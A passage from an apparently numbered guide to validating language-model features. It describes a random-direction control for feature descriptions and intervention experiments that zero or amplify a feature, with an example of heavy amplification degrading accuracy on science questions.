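4. Run the same search on a few random directions of the same length as the encoder direction. Mix the resulting prompts with those for the feature, and ask someone who does not know which is which to describe each set. Then check how well the descriptions predict the values on new text. If those for the random directions do just as well, the description is weak evidence that the feature means anything.
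5. Intervene on the feature and look at the output. In ordinary passages where it fires, set its activation to zero, then raise it, and record which next tokens change most. Compare it with other features at strengths that alter the model's predictions by a similar amount. Very strong interventions can damage the model's output in general: when Ma and colleagues added one feature at twice its highest activation, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%.
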